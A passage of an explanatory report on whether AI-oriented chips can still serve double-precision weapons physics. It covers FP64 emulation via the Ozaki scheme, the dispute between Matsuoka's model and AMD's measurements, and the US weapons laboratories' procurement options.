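The method dates from the 1960s, when programmers used it to make a good answer slightly more accurate. Later they deliberately lowered the precision to save time, but on most hardware this only roughly doubled the speed (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*). The gain is much larger on AI hardware.

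Refinement can fail if the rough inverse is too inaccurate. If the rough inverse of 7 were 0.3 instead of 0.14, each round would make the error 10 per cent larger. Something similar happens in a large system when some equations almost repeat others, because small rounding errors then cause large errors in the rough solution. A method called GMRES, which computes the best combination of all the corrections so far, can handle harder cases, but it can also fail.

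The HPL-MxP benchmark is built on this idea. An entrant has to reach the same final accuracy as in Linpack, and the score counts the operations that Linpack would have needed, whatever precision the entrant uses. Dongarra and Luszczek generate the test matrix so that the program never has to reorder the equations to control rounding errors. Real problems may lack this property, so the scores show what is possible in favourable cases.

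A third benchmark, HPCG, is closer to much of what physics codes do. It solves a sparse system, and memory limits its speed. The scores below are in exaflops. El Capitan's mixed-precision score comes from HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, Frontier's from HPE (2025) and Aurora's from Goto and colleagues. The other scores come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) and *HPCG* (2026).

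| Machine | HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | Linpack (FP64) | Ratio of the two | HPCG (sparse, FP64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 1.81 | 9.2 | 0.017 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 1.35 | 8.4 | 0.014 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 1.01 | 11.5 | 0.006 |
| LineShine (China) | 7.9 | 2.20 | 3.6 | 0.022 |

El Capitan's measured speed depends greatly on the calculation. It runs the mixed-precision test nine times as fast as Linpack and about 960 times as fast as the sparse test.

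LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the world's fastest computer on both Linpack and HPCG, and it has no accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes LineShine's small gain from mixed precision largely to their absence. Japan's older Fugaku, which also lacks accelerators, has only a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed but 92 per cent of its HPCG speed. A country that prioritises sparse physics calculations over AI evidently doesn't need AI chips to do them well.

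### What the three fields share

Weapons physics, biology and machine learning all use dense matrix multiplication. It dominates machine learning, and biologists can use it when their data are small whole numbers or when a trained model replaces the simulation. In weapons physics it is a minor part of the work, and the matrices are often too small or the required precision too high for the AI units to help much. Iterative refinement slightly increases the overlap. It helps memory-limited programs much less, because storing a number in 32 bits instead of 64 at best doubles their speed, however fast the low-precision units are.

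A sparse solver, a grid update and a language model serving one user all do roughly one operation or less per byte moved from memory, so their speed rises almost in proportion to memory bandwidth. When AI companies pay for faster high-bandwidth memory, weapons codes also run faster, without being rewritten.

The fields also share a need for good networks, because large physics codes and AI training both constantly exchange data between chips. Even the Linpack benchmark depends on the network. Goto and colleagues found that communication outweighs arithmetic towards the end of a run on Aurora, as the remaining part of the matrix shrinks.

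AI customers and laboratories both need high memory bandwidth and fast networks, so a chip company that cut either would lose customers in both groups. Laboratories also need double-precision circuits, but hardly any AI customer would notice if the company removed most of them.

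## Can chips built for AI do double-precision physics?

In 2025 Nvidia removed nearly all the double-precision (FP64) hardware from its newest data-centre GPU. The B200, from 2024, reaches about 40 teraflops in FP64, while its successor, the B300, reaches about 1.3. Software can produce double-precision results on a B300 much faster than its FP64 hardware can, by combining many low-precision operations. This works for large matrix multiplications, but researchers disagree about whether it can work for most other physics calculations. Both sides have an interest in the outcome.

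### FP64 on seven chips

The table gives peak speeds from the makers' specifications, without the "sparse" mode that doubles many advertised figures. Where a specification covers a whole system, the figure for one chip is the total divided by the number of GPUs.

| Chip | FP64 (teraflops) | FP8 (petaflops) | FP4 (petaflops) | Memory (trillion bytes per second) | FP64 ridge point (operations per byte) |
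|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 34 | 2 | none | 3.35 | 10 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 40 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | 17.5 | 35 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 79 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 9.8 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5 | 20 | 40 | 23.3 | 0.21 |
| AMD MI430X (2027, projected) | 288 | not listed | 9.2 | 23.3 | 12 |

NVIDIA lists a double-precision (FP64) speed of 270 teraflops for eight H100s, or about 34 each, and twice that when they use their tensor cores. It lists 80 teraflops for a pair of B200s, or 40 each, but only 100 for a rack of 72 B300s, or about 1.4 each. A B300 can do about 3,800 8-bit (FP8) operations in the time it needs for one in FP64, compared with about 58 for an H100, based on the FP8 speed in an NVIDIA datasheet.

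Rubin partly reverses the cut. NVIDIA rates it at 33 teraflops, roughly the same as the H100, with more than six times the H100's memory bandwidth. The bandwidth may be lower, however. NVIDIA quotes 19.2 trillion bytes per second for Rubin chips in its 72-GPU rack, which would raise the ridge point to 1.7. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* said memory suppliers had trouble reaching the original target.

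AMD has also moved away from FP64, though more slowly at first. heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X* reported that the company halved the FP64 speed of its matrix units in that generation. AMD has since split its range. The MI455X, which it launched in July 2026 for AI, has 5 teraflops of FP64. The MI430X, which it expects to sell to scientific and government customers from 2027, should have 288 teraflops of FP64 but less than a quarter of the MI455X's FP4 speed, a rough indication of what a chip maker gives up to keep double precision.

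### When memory stops being the limit

The B300's FP64 units are too slow to keep up with its memory, even for the simple grid update from the previous section. The H100's memory can supply enough data to run that update at about 1.5 teraflops, while the B300's FP64 units stop at 1.3. The B300 would therefore run it slightly slower than the H100, which is three years older and has less than half the bandwidth. So the common defence of the FP64 cuts, that slower arithmetic doesn't matter because memory limits most physics codes anyway, does not hold for this update.

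The MI455X has the same problem. Its memory could support about 10 teraflops on the grid update, but its FP64 units deliver 5. Rubin's ridge point of 1.5 operations per byte is still high enough that grid updates and sparse matrices could use its full bandwidth. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, at 1.1 to 1.6, would be at the limit.

Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work at AMD, estimated how common the problem would be. They measured 131 kernels (the inner loops where a program spends most of its time) on AMD's MI350X and MI355X, and most were limited by memory. They compared each kernel's arithmetic intensity with the ridge points of the newer chips. About 50 of the 131 would be limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X. They projected these figures from the newer chips' specifications, without running the kernels on them.

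### The Ozaki scheme with slices

FP64 emulation uses the low-precision matrix units to try to make up the shortfall. Most work on it uses the Ozaki scheme, which dates from 2012. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) describes the original version, in which the program cuts each number into slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results.

Long multiplication works the same way. Suppose a machine can multiply only single digits and has to work out 47 × 36. It splits 47 into 4 and 7, and 36 into 3 and 6. The four products are 4 × 3 = 12, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21 and 7 × 6 = 42. Shifting each product to its proper place and adding them gives 1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692, the exact answer.

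To multiply two matrices, the program first splits each one into several matrices. One holds the leading slice of every entry, another holds the next slice, and so on. The program then multiplies every slice matrix from the first original by every slice matrix from the second. These are ordinary low-precision matrix multiplications, so the tensor cores can do them at full speed.

The method works because the tensor cores make no rounding errors when they multiply and add the slices. An INT8 number holds a sign and 7 binary digits, so a 53-digit FP64 number needs eight slices. The product of two slices has at most 14 digits. Adding up 4,096 of these products can bring the sum to 26 digits, and the chip's running total has room for 31. The program rounds only when it combines the results.

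Eight slices on each side require up to 64 matrix multiplications, although the program can skip some products of the smallest slices. A ninth slice on each side would raise the maximum by 17. The count also depends on how many digits the running total can hold. With FP16 slices, the total is an FP32 number with only 24 binary digits, so longer sums need thinner slices and so more multiplications. Mukunoki calculates that FP16 needs 25 multiplications for sums of 16 terms and 81 for sums of 16,384. FP8 needs 121 in both cases, because its slices are already thin enough for the total to hold the longer sum.

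### The Ozaki scheme with remainders

In 2025 Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura proposed a second version, which needs far fewer multiplications. It represents each whole number by the remainders left after dividing it by a few other whole numbers, called moduli. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, these remainders identify the number uniquely if no two moduli share a common factor and the number is smaller than the product of the moduli. A program can add and multiply the remainders instead of the numbers themselves.

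Take the moduli 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 105. Multiplying the matrix with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7) by the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (6, 2) in the ordinary way gives a matrix with rows (42, 13) and (50, 16).

To multiply the matrices using remainders, the program starts with the modulus 5. The first matrix becomes (3, 0) and (2, 2), and the second becomes (4, 1) and (1, 2). The top left entry of the product is 3 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. The program does the same for the other entries, then repeats the multiplication with the moduli 3 and 7.

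It then has three remainders for each entry. To rebuild the entry, it multiplies the remainder for 3 by 70, the remainder for 5 by 21 and the remainder for 7 by 15. It adds the results and subtracts 105 from the sum until the answer is below 105. The weight 70 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and no remainder when divided by 5 or 7, so it affects only the remainder for 3. The weights 21 and 15 do the same for 5 and 7.

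| Entry | Remainder for 3 | Remainder for 5 | Remainder for 7 | Weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | 6 | 223 | 13 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 155 | 50 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 121 | 16 |

The three multiplications never used an input larger than 6. But if an entry of the true product had been 147, the program would have returned 42, because both numbers leave the same remainders when divided by the moduli. The program needs enough moduli to cover the largest possible answer.

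For FP64 matrices, the program scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, then rounds the entries to whole numbers of up to 53 binary digits. A product of two entries has up to 106 digits. Adding 16,384 of these products takes up to 14 more digits, and the sign takes one, for a total of 121. Moduli just below 256 have remainders that fit in INT8, and each modulus covers nearly 8 digits, so 16 of them are enough. The program therefore does 16 matrix multiplications instead of about 64, and each extra modulus adds only one more.

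### FP8, FP4 and the count that matters

Nvidia has slowed INT8 operations on its newest chips because AI developers now prefer low-precision floating-point formats. The B300 does INT8 operations at about a thirtieth of the B200's speed. Researchers have therefore moved both versions of the scheme to FP8 and FP4.

FP8 has too few digits to hold a remainder of up to 255, so the program splits each remainder into two parts. Multiplying two split remainders would normally take four products, but algebraic shortcuts reduce this to three.

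FP4 is harder, because its 15 values have gaps between them. Doubling them gives the whole numbers 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12, which leaves out 5, for example. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fill the gaps by using the doubled values as digits in base 13. The number 5 is 1 × 13 − 8, so its digits are 1 and −8. A program can write any whole number exactly this way.

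| Version | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | about 64 | 121 | 225 |
| Remainders | 16 | 37 to 39 | 75 |

Each entry is the number of low-precision matrix multiplications that replace one in FP64. Dividing a chip's low-precision speed by this number gives the highest speed that emulation could reach. For a B300 using remainders, this limit is about 10 teraflops with INT8, 135 with FP8 and 200 with FP4. Hayashi and colleagues ran their FP4 program on a different chip, the RTX PRO 6000, where FP4 is only twice as fast as FP8. Their program was about as fast as the existing FP8 program, and faster on matrices 16,384 numbers wide.

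Mukunoki replaced the few remaining FP64 steps, such as splitting the numbers, with integer instructions, so the scheme can run on a processor that has no FP64 hardware.

### Nvidia's built-in emulation

In October 2025 Nvidia added emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library of matrix routines, according to Matsuoka. Programs that already use cuBLAS for matrix multiplication therefore need little new code. Hayashi and colleagues describe a feature called ADP, which automatically chooses the number of slices needed to guarantee FP64 accuracy. Difficult data need more slices and therefore take longer.

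Nvidia now advertises the emulated speed. Its specifications for Rubin list 200 teraflops for FP64 matrix multiplication, with a note that this is a peak figure for emulation on the tensor cores. That is six times Rubin's native speed of 33 teraflops and three times the native speed of the H100's tensor cores. Emulation speeds up only matrix multiplication, so physicists' other FP64 calculations are still limited to 33 teraflops. Export regulators will have to decide which of the two speeds to count.

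Even for matrices, 200 teraflops is only 42 per cent of the 473 teraflops that Matsuoka calculates from Rubin's FP8 speed. Matsuoka suspects that Nvidia measured matrices of moderate size, on which the chip spends much of its time converting numbers. Repeating the test on a range of sizes would show whether this explains the gap.

### Matsuoka's case for FP8

Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, wants to extend emulation far beyond programs that already multiply large matrices. He argues that FP8 matrix units can do most of the multiplying in the matrix-dominated parts of double-precision science. He starts with the dwarfs, the standard list of numerical methods. He reasons that if programmers can recast each relevant dwarf as matrix multiplication that the Ozaki scheme can emulate, then emulation will also work for solvers built from those dwarfs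 and for applications built from those solvers.

Emulation multiplies the amount of arithmetic, which could make it too slow, but Matsuoka argues that AI chips have enough spare arithmetic capacity. A grid update needs only about 3.5 teraflops to keep up with a B300's memory. The chip's native FP64 units can't deliver that, but FP8 emulation has a maximum of 135 teraflops. If emulation came anywhere near that maximum, memory would again limit the speed, as it did on older chips.

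This depends on three conditions. First, the program has to create the remainders on the chip, use them there and discard them. The twelve sets of remainders for a single number take up 30 bytes, compared with 8 for the number itself, so writing them to memory would nearly quadruple the traffic. Second, the program has to convert numbers while it fetches data and multiplies matrices, so that no step holds up the others. Third, the values have to lie within a range the scheme can handle. Native FP64 units take over any rows that fall outside it.

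The weak point turned out to be converting incoming numbers into remainders. Matsuoka's first versions, in June and early July 2026, left out the work this takes, as three Nvidia researchers, Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday, pointed out. The chip's ordinary integer units do most of this work. Existing software takes about 16 instructions per modulus, or about 190 to prepare one number with twelve moduli. In a large matrix multiplication, the chip then uses that number thousands of times, so the conversion hardly matters. When it multiplies a sparse matrix by a list, it uses each matrix entry only once, so the conversion work isn't spread over many uses.

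Matsuoka now makes these exceptions:

- Native FP64 units should handle the product of a single list with a matrix, whether sparse or dense, unless conversion becomes much cheaper. For dense matrices the break-even point is about 7 instructions per modulus. Matsuoka has designs that would need between 4 and 7, but has yet to measure them.
- A three-dimensional Fourier transform on a grid of 1,024 points a side would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300, although the memory could move the data in 12.9. Emulation would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the chip's native FP64.
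- Very large matrix multiplications would reach about half of the theoretical ceiling, or 235 teraflops on Rubin. With a more cautious assumption about Rubin's integer units, the figure falls to about 148.

Adding up long lists of numbers isn't matrix work, so Matsuoka would do it in FP32, with a correction that keeps track of the error from each rounding.

Matsuoka projects that, if all the conditions hold, a B300 would match or beat an H100 on every workload in the model. With today's conversion overhead, a B300 that mixed native and emulated arithmetic would come within 7 per cent of the H100. Matching an H100 would still be a shortfall for memory-limited code, which should run 2.4 times as fast on a B300 because the B300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth.

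These results come from a model, and measurements are to follow in a later paper. The paper reached its 37th revision in September 2026, and some of the changes were large. The ceiling for Rubin rose more than fourfold when Nvidia published a higher FP8 speed, and the estimate for the Fourier transform went from about 18 milliseconds to between 63 and 87. Matsuoka has been open about these corrections, but they show how much the case depends on numbers nobody has measured. RIKEN also has an interest in the result. It develops GEMMul8, the leading free program for emulation with remainders, and like any centre that buys supercomputers, it would save money if ordinary AI chips were good enough.

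### What AMD measured

Świrydowicz and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They profiled 47 configurations of 11 applications and benchmarks, most of them the proxy applications described in the previous section. Large matrix multiplications dominated the FP64 work in only one of the 11, Linpack. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10 per cent of scientific computing.

The 10 per cent is a rough estimate. One program in 11 is 9 per cent, and AMD's researchers chose the programs instead of sampling what supercomputers run. One of the 11 only tests memory speed, and none represents quantum chemistry, which does use large dense matrices. The selection is much better for judging weapons physics, because six of the programs imitate hydrodynamics, heat conduction or particle transport.

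The two sides are also considering different codes. AMD's researchers profiled codes as they are written now, while Matsuoka's argument is about codes rewritten around matrix multiplication. His argument could still be right despite the finding that few such codes exist today. That depends on whether the rewritten codes would be fast enough to justify the effort, which neither side has tested.

AMD's speed tests are more informative than the 10 per cent figure. The researchers multiplied square matrices of different sizes on three GPUs, both natively and with RIKEN's GEMMul8. GEMMul8 used 16 moduli for INT8 and 12 for FP8. The table shows the results in teraflops.

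| Matrix width | MI355X, native | MI355X, INT8 | B200, native | B200, INT8 | B300, native | B300, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 66 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 16,384 | 69 | 124 | 36 | 131 | 1.1 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 |

On the largest matrices, emulation makes the B300 67 times as fast as its own FP64 units. That is slightly faster than an MI355X running native FP64 and twice as fast as a B200 doing the same. But the B300 beats the B200's native FP64 only on matrices at least 8,192 wide. Emulation performs worse on small matrices because conversion takes a larger share of the time, since conversion work grows with the square of the width and multiplication work grows with the cube.

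The best B300 result is 55 per cent of the 135-teraflop ceiling, so better software could still improve it. AMD's researchers put the theoretical gain on a B300 at up to 641-fold, which is about six times too high because they used Nvidia's sparse-mode speed and counted one FP8 multiplication per modulus, where GEMMul8 does three. Awkward matrix sizes also slow emulated multiplication more than native multiplication. Going from a width of 4,096 to 4,097 slowed the native version by less than 5 per cent and could slow the emulated version by more than 25 per cent.

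Memory use was a bigger problem. Three FP64 matrices 40,960 wide take up about 37.5 gigabytes. INT8 emulation raised the total to between 100 and 120 gigabytes, roughly three times as much, and the B200 ran out of memory. FP8 emulation needs even more. AMD's figures imply a total of about five times the native requirement for matrices 32,768 wide. That is a serious drawback for a laboratory whose simulations already fill the machine's memory. GEMMul8 needs the extra space because it stores the remainders in memory, which Matsuoka's design is meant to avoid.

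### Accuracy and badly scaled numbers

AMD's researchers found that, with enough moduli, emulated and native results agreed closely, however much the matrices magnified small errors in the input. They had expected accuracy problems with matrices that turn such errors into large errors in the answer.

A different test did cause errors. The researchers multiplied each column of the first matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the second by the same number, which leaves the true product unchanged. The native FP64 result also stayed the same, because scaling by a power of two changes only a number's exponent. The emulated result lost accuracy even when the powers were modest, and was badly wrong once they ranged more widely than about 2^-34 to 2^34.

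The cause is the shared scaling of each row and column. Suppose the row is (1,000, 0.001) and the column is (0.001, 1,000). The correct answer is 1 + 1 = 2. If the scheme keeps four digits, counted from the largest entry, the row becomes (1,000, 0), the column becomes (0, 1,000), and the answer becomes 0. FP64 avoids this because every number has its own exponent.

Physics codes often combine quantities of very different sizes, such as a pressure and a fraction of a volume. Programmers can usually rescale them if they know they need to. Nvidia's ADP is meant to handle such cases by using more slices, but AMD's researchers tested RIKEN's program, not Nvidia's library.

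With emulation, the same inputs gave identical results, down to the last digit, on all three GPUs. Native FP64 results differed slightly between chips because each adds up the numbers in a different order. Emulation's consistency is a clear advantage for laboratories that compare runs from different machines.

All six researchers work for AMD, which plans to sell a chip with 288 teraflops of native FP64, and they recommend that chip by name in their paper. They also say that AMD's MI455X can't replace a scientific GPU, which doesn't help AMD sell that chip. They published their test code, so Nvidia or anyone else with the hardware can check the measurements.

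### Which physics codes would gain

Linpack would gain the most from emulation, so it would become an even worse guide to how fast a machine runs physics codes. Codes that model the electrons in a material would speed up partly, because they multiply large dense matrices but often also need Fourier transforms.

Hydrodynamics codes such as Laghos would probably gain little from emulation, because their dense matrices are small, each covering only one cell. On a B200, emulated multiplication of matrices 512 wide ran at a tenth of the native speed. Processing many cells together might not help much either, because the size of a single cell would still determine the length of the sums. AMD's researchers found, in tests that included non-square matrices, that the gain depended on this length.

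A laboratory risks more by choosing the wrong AI chip than by using AI chips at all. Rubin's native FP64 is fast enough to keep up with its memory, so grid updates and sparse solvers don't need emulation there and could run about six times as fast as on an H100. On a B300 or MI455X, they would need the rewritten kernels that Matsuoka proposes.

Biologists have less to worry about, because their molecular dynamics programs rely on single-precision (FP32) performance, which Nvidia has not cut. The B200 and B300 both reach 75 teraflops in FP32, and Rubin reaches 130.

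The largest gap in the evidence is tests on complete applications. AMD's researchers timed single multiplications and plan to test full solvers and machines with many nodes. They will also test the MI430X when it arrives in 2027. Their study does not cover electricity use, which limits the size of every large machine, and 37 FP8 multiplications could use more or less energy than one in FP64. For the weapons laboratories, the most useful number would be the share of time their classified codes spend on large dense matrices. The laboratories could measure this, and perhaps publish it without revealing anything about a weapon.

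## What can the laboratories do when the market stops building what they need?

Steve Monk manages the high-performance computing team at Sandia, where supercomputers simulate, among other things, how a hypersonic weapon flies through the atmosphere. In May 2026 he said looking ahead was "a bit stressful", according to Republic World. Sandia has two problems that may need separate solutions. Chip companies are short of supplies, and they increasingly design for AI customers, who have little use for double precision.

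Sandia National Laboratories says its El Dorado computer has the same architecture as El Capitan and is the fastest it has ever had, but the worry is about what the laboratory will be able to buy next.

### Chips from a newcomer

Sandia is testing Maverick-2, a dataflow accelerator from the Israeli startup NextSilicon. For each instruction in a program, a GPU fetches the instruction, reads the inputs from small stores on the chip, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. On a dataflow chip, software lays out the steps of the calculation across the hardware and connects them, so that each result goes straight to the unit that needs it next. In the simple grid update, for example, one unit could do the multiplication and others the additions, with new cells entering at one end while finished ones leave at the other. Maverick-2 can also change this layout while the program runs, to suit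 what the program is doing at the time.

The design saves some of the time and electricity a GPU uses to handle instructions and move intermediate results. But the roofline still applies, so memory bandwidth limits a grid update. The chip should help most with programs that run far below the roofline on a GPU because they branch a lot or read from scattered places in memory, and multiphysics weapons codes do both.

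Sandia's test machine, Spectra, has 64 nodes and 128 of NextSilicon's accelerators. Sandia runs it for all three weapons laboratories under Vanguard, a programme that tests unproven hardware before anyone orders a large machine. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting*, NextSilicon's chief executive, Elad Raz, promises up to ten times the performance at half the power, without users having to rewrite their programs. Avoiding rewrites would matter a great deal to laboratories that have spent years moving codes from one kind of chip to another.

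Little published evidence supports the promise. In May 2026 Spectra passed its acceptance tests, which included the sparse benchmark HPCG, the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS and SPARTA, a Monte Carlo code for thin gases. NextSilicon's *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance* (2026) quotes James Laros, who leads Vanguard, as saying the machine met Sandia's criteria "for this phase in the program". The announcement gives no speeds, so it shows that the programs run and the machine is stable, but not that Spectra is faster than a GPU machine of the same price. Hackaday's *NextSilicon’s Maverick-2* (2026) notes that outsiders have little to go on besides the company's own claims, and that chips this large must be expensive to make.

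Sandia was due to decide in autumn 2026 whether to move on to problems that closely resemble its nuclear security work. Neither Sandia nor NextSilicon appears to have announced the decision by early December. On 17 November, NextSilicon said it had delivered four accelerators to Los Alamos, which will use them to run multiphysics codes. So at least one other weapons laboratory is still interested, though four accelerators are a very small commitment.

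NextSilicon's small size is a bigger risk than its technology. It has about 350 employees and has raised $303 million since 2017. That sum is about 2 per cent of what Nvidia spent on research in its financial year to January 2025. NextSilicon also has to compete for scarce factory capacity and components. Laros justified the tests to the Albuquerque Journal by asking what the laboratory would do if it had only one technology and "it just went away". That could easily happen to a startup's chip, since much larger companies dropped the successors to the processors in Los Alamos's Roadrunner and Argonne's Aurora.

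Vanguard's earlier machine, Astra, suggests that such a test can be useful even if the laboratories never place a large order with the company involved. In 2018, Astra was the fastest supercomputer built on Arm processors, which had previously been used mostly in phones and other small devices. The compilers and mathematical libraries were untested for this kind of work. Los Alamos later installed Venado, a full-size machine that uses Nvidia's Arm-based processors, and has since ordered more of those processors.

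Livermore has taken a more conservative precaution by deploying a CPU cluster. The cluster, Lynx, entered production in June 2026 and has 952 nodes with Intel Xeon CPUs, according to Jamison (2026), in *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*. Its network comes from Cornelis, a small supplier that NNSA has worked with for years. A CPU cluster uses more electricity for the same arithmetic, but it handles irregular codes well and does not depend on what AI companies want from a GPU.

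### Designing a machine with Nvidia

Los Alamos has chosen to work with the dominant supplier, Nvidia. HPE will build the laboratory's next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which combines Rubin GPUs with an Arm-based CPU called Vera. Mission will run classified weapons codes, and NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be operational in late 2027. Vision is for unclassified research, as is Veritas, a smaller machine the laboratory added in 2026.

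Los Alamos is installing the hardware in stages. NNSA (2026) announced in July that the first Vera server would arrive for testing that summer. Starlight, a larger system and the first of three parts of Mission, was due later in the year. The rest should follow in 2027 and 2028.

Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory analysed their workloads with Nvidia, compared alternative designs and assessed the chips before production, according to the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for advanced systems, says they focused on needs the market was largely failing to meet, especially memory bandwidth per CPU core and support for irregular programs. The laboratory expects each Vera CPU to deliver over three times the performance of a CPU in Crossroads, its current machine, with more than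 four times the memory per core.

Los Alamos expects each Rubin GPU to have over 12 times the AI performance of the Hopper GPUs in Venado. But Rubin's native double-precision speed is about the same as Hopper's, so physics codes will gain mainly from faster memory.

TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin* reports that Mission will have 2,160 Rubin GPUs. If so, their combined FP64 peak would be about 71 petaflops (2,160 × 33 teraflops), a fortieth of El Capitan's. Their combined memory bandwidth, which matters more for most weapons codes, would be about a fifth of El Capitan's. Neither figure includes the CPU-only part of Mission, where much of the laboratory's design effort seems to have gone.

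Los Alamos is vulnerable because it depends on Nvidia, which will supply the CPUs, GPUs and InfiniBand network for its Mission supercomputer. A change in Nvidia's plans would affect almost every part of Mission's successor. The weapons programme as a whole is better protected, because Livermore and Sandia use AMD processors.

### Sharing AI machines with the companies

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, using the national laboratories' computers and data. The order put the Department of Energy in charge. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments in July 2026, along with the first 278 projects. The mission's official list of challenges includes early detection of biological threats and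 faster design of weapons systems.

The department is adding several large machines at its science laboratories, on two quite different sets of terms.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | The department and AMD both invest and share the time |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle |
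| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, including industry investment and uses |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Competitive purchase |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Rubin | The department's next flagship machine, built by Dell |

Lux is the first machine under the new terms to open to users. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis Mission projects and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). (A node-hour is one node working for one hour.) TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) says AMD's share is for sale. Early projects include river-flow forecasts for hydropower and a system of AI agents that helps design fusion power plants.

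The Argonne machines follow the same model. WWT's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, a repost of the laboratory's announcement, describes the model as shared investment and shared computing power. The announcements concentrate on the machines' speeds, but how much each side pays and how time on Solstice will be divided matter more.

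The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery, both at Oak Ridge, at more than $1 billion. It applies the new model to Lux and says the department is buying Discovery in the traditional way. Reports have sometimes blurred this distinction. A Reuters story in IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025) cites an official who said that the department would host both computers while the companies provided the machines and the capital.

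A traditional purchase, in which companies compete to meet the laboratory's own requirements, takes years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025) gives a delivery date of 2028 for Discovery, and Reuters reported that the machine would be ready for work in 2029. Lux opened about 13 months after its announcement, although the department had promised it for early 2026. Lux was quick partly because AMD was already selling its chip, the MI355X, which also meant that Oak Ridge had no chance to influence the chip.

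Laboratories that can't get the chips they want might still do well at physics on the shared machines, because those machines are so large. NVIDIA originally said Solstice would use Blackwell GPUs. With 100,000 B200s, it would have an FP64 peak of 4 exaflops, well above El Capitan's 2.79. With B300s, the peak would be only 0.13. *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, gentic.news' AI-generated summary of a post on Nvidia's blog, suggests that the plan has changed to Vera Rubin, which would give about 3.3 exaflops and roughly nine times El Capitan's memory bandwidth.

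But Argonne and Oak Ridge are open-science laboratories, and classified codes are unlikely to run on a machine that a company shares or rents out. For the weapons laboratories, these partnerships mainly relieve pressure from unclassified work. They also don't ease the chip shortage, since the government is now helping to pay for some of the largest AI clusters.

### Replacing part of the simulation with AI

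The laboratories could also reduce their need for double precision by simulating less. Researchers run a physics code many times with different inputs, then train a model to predict the output from the input. This model, called a surrogate, predicts the result in a small fraction of the time the code takes. If it is a neural network, it runs on the low-precision hardware that chip companies most want to sell.

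Sandia National Laboratories describes an automated system its researchers built to predict how molecules behave on the surface of a catalyst, depending on how much of the surface they cover. The system uses decision trees, which sort molecular structures by the patterns of atoms they contain, and it needs relatively little data. A decision tree is easier to check than a neural network because a chemist can follow the questions that led to a prediction and see whether they make sense.

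Developers usually check a surrogate by holding back some of the simulations during training and comparing the model's predictions with them. This catches errors only within the range of cases that the simulations cover. It can't reveal a mistake in the physics code itself, because the surrogate learns that mistake too, so finding one requires experiments. Surrogates therefore share the weakness of the old calibrated weapons codes, and designers of new and modified warheads will often need predictions for cases near the edge of the data or beyond it.

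A surrogate also has to learn from accurate simulations, and checking it under conditions it wasn't trained on requires more of them. It can replace many of the laboratories' routine runs, but they will still need machines that can simulate the physics accurately.

AI agents may increase the demand for simulation. An agent that proposes hundreds of designs in an afternoon needs a way to test them, which in most cases will be a physics code. Los Alamos wants Mission and Vision to run agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, said the new machines would cut discovery time "from months to minutes", though NNSA's announcement includes no example.

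### Who has the leverage?

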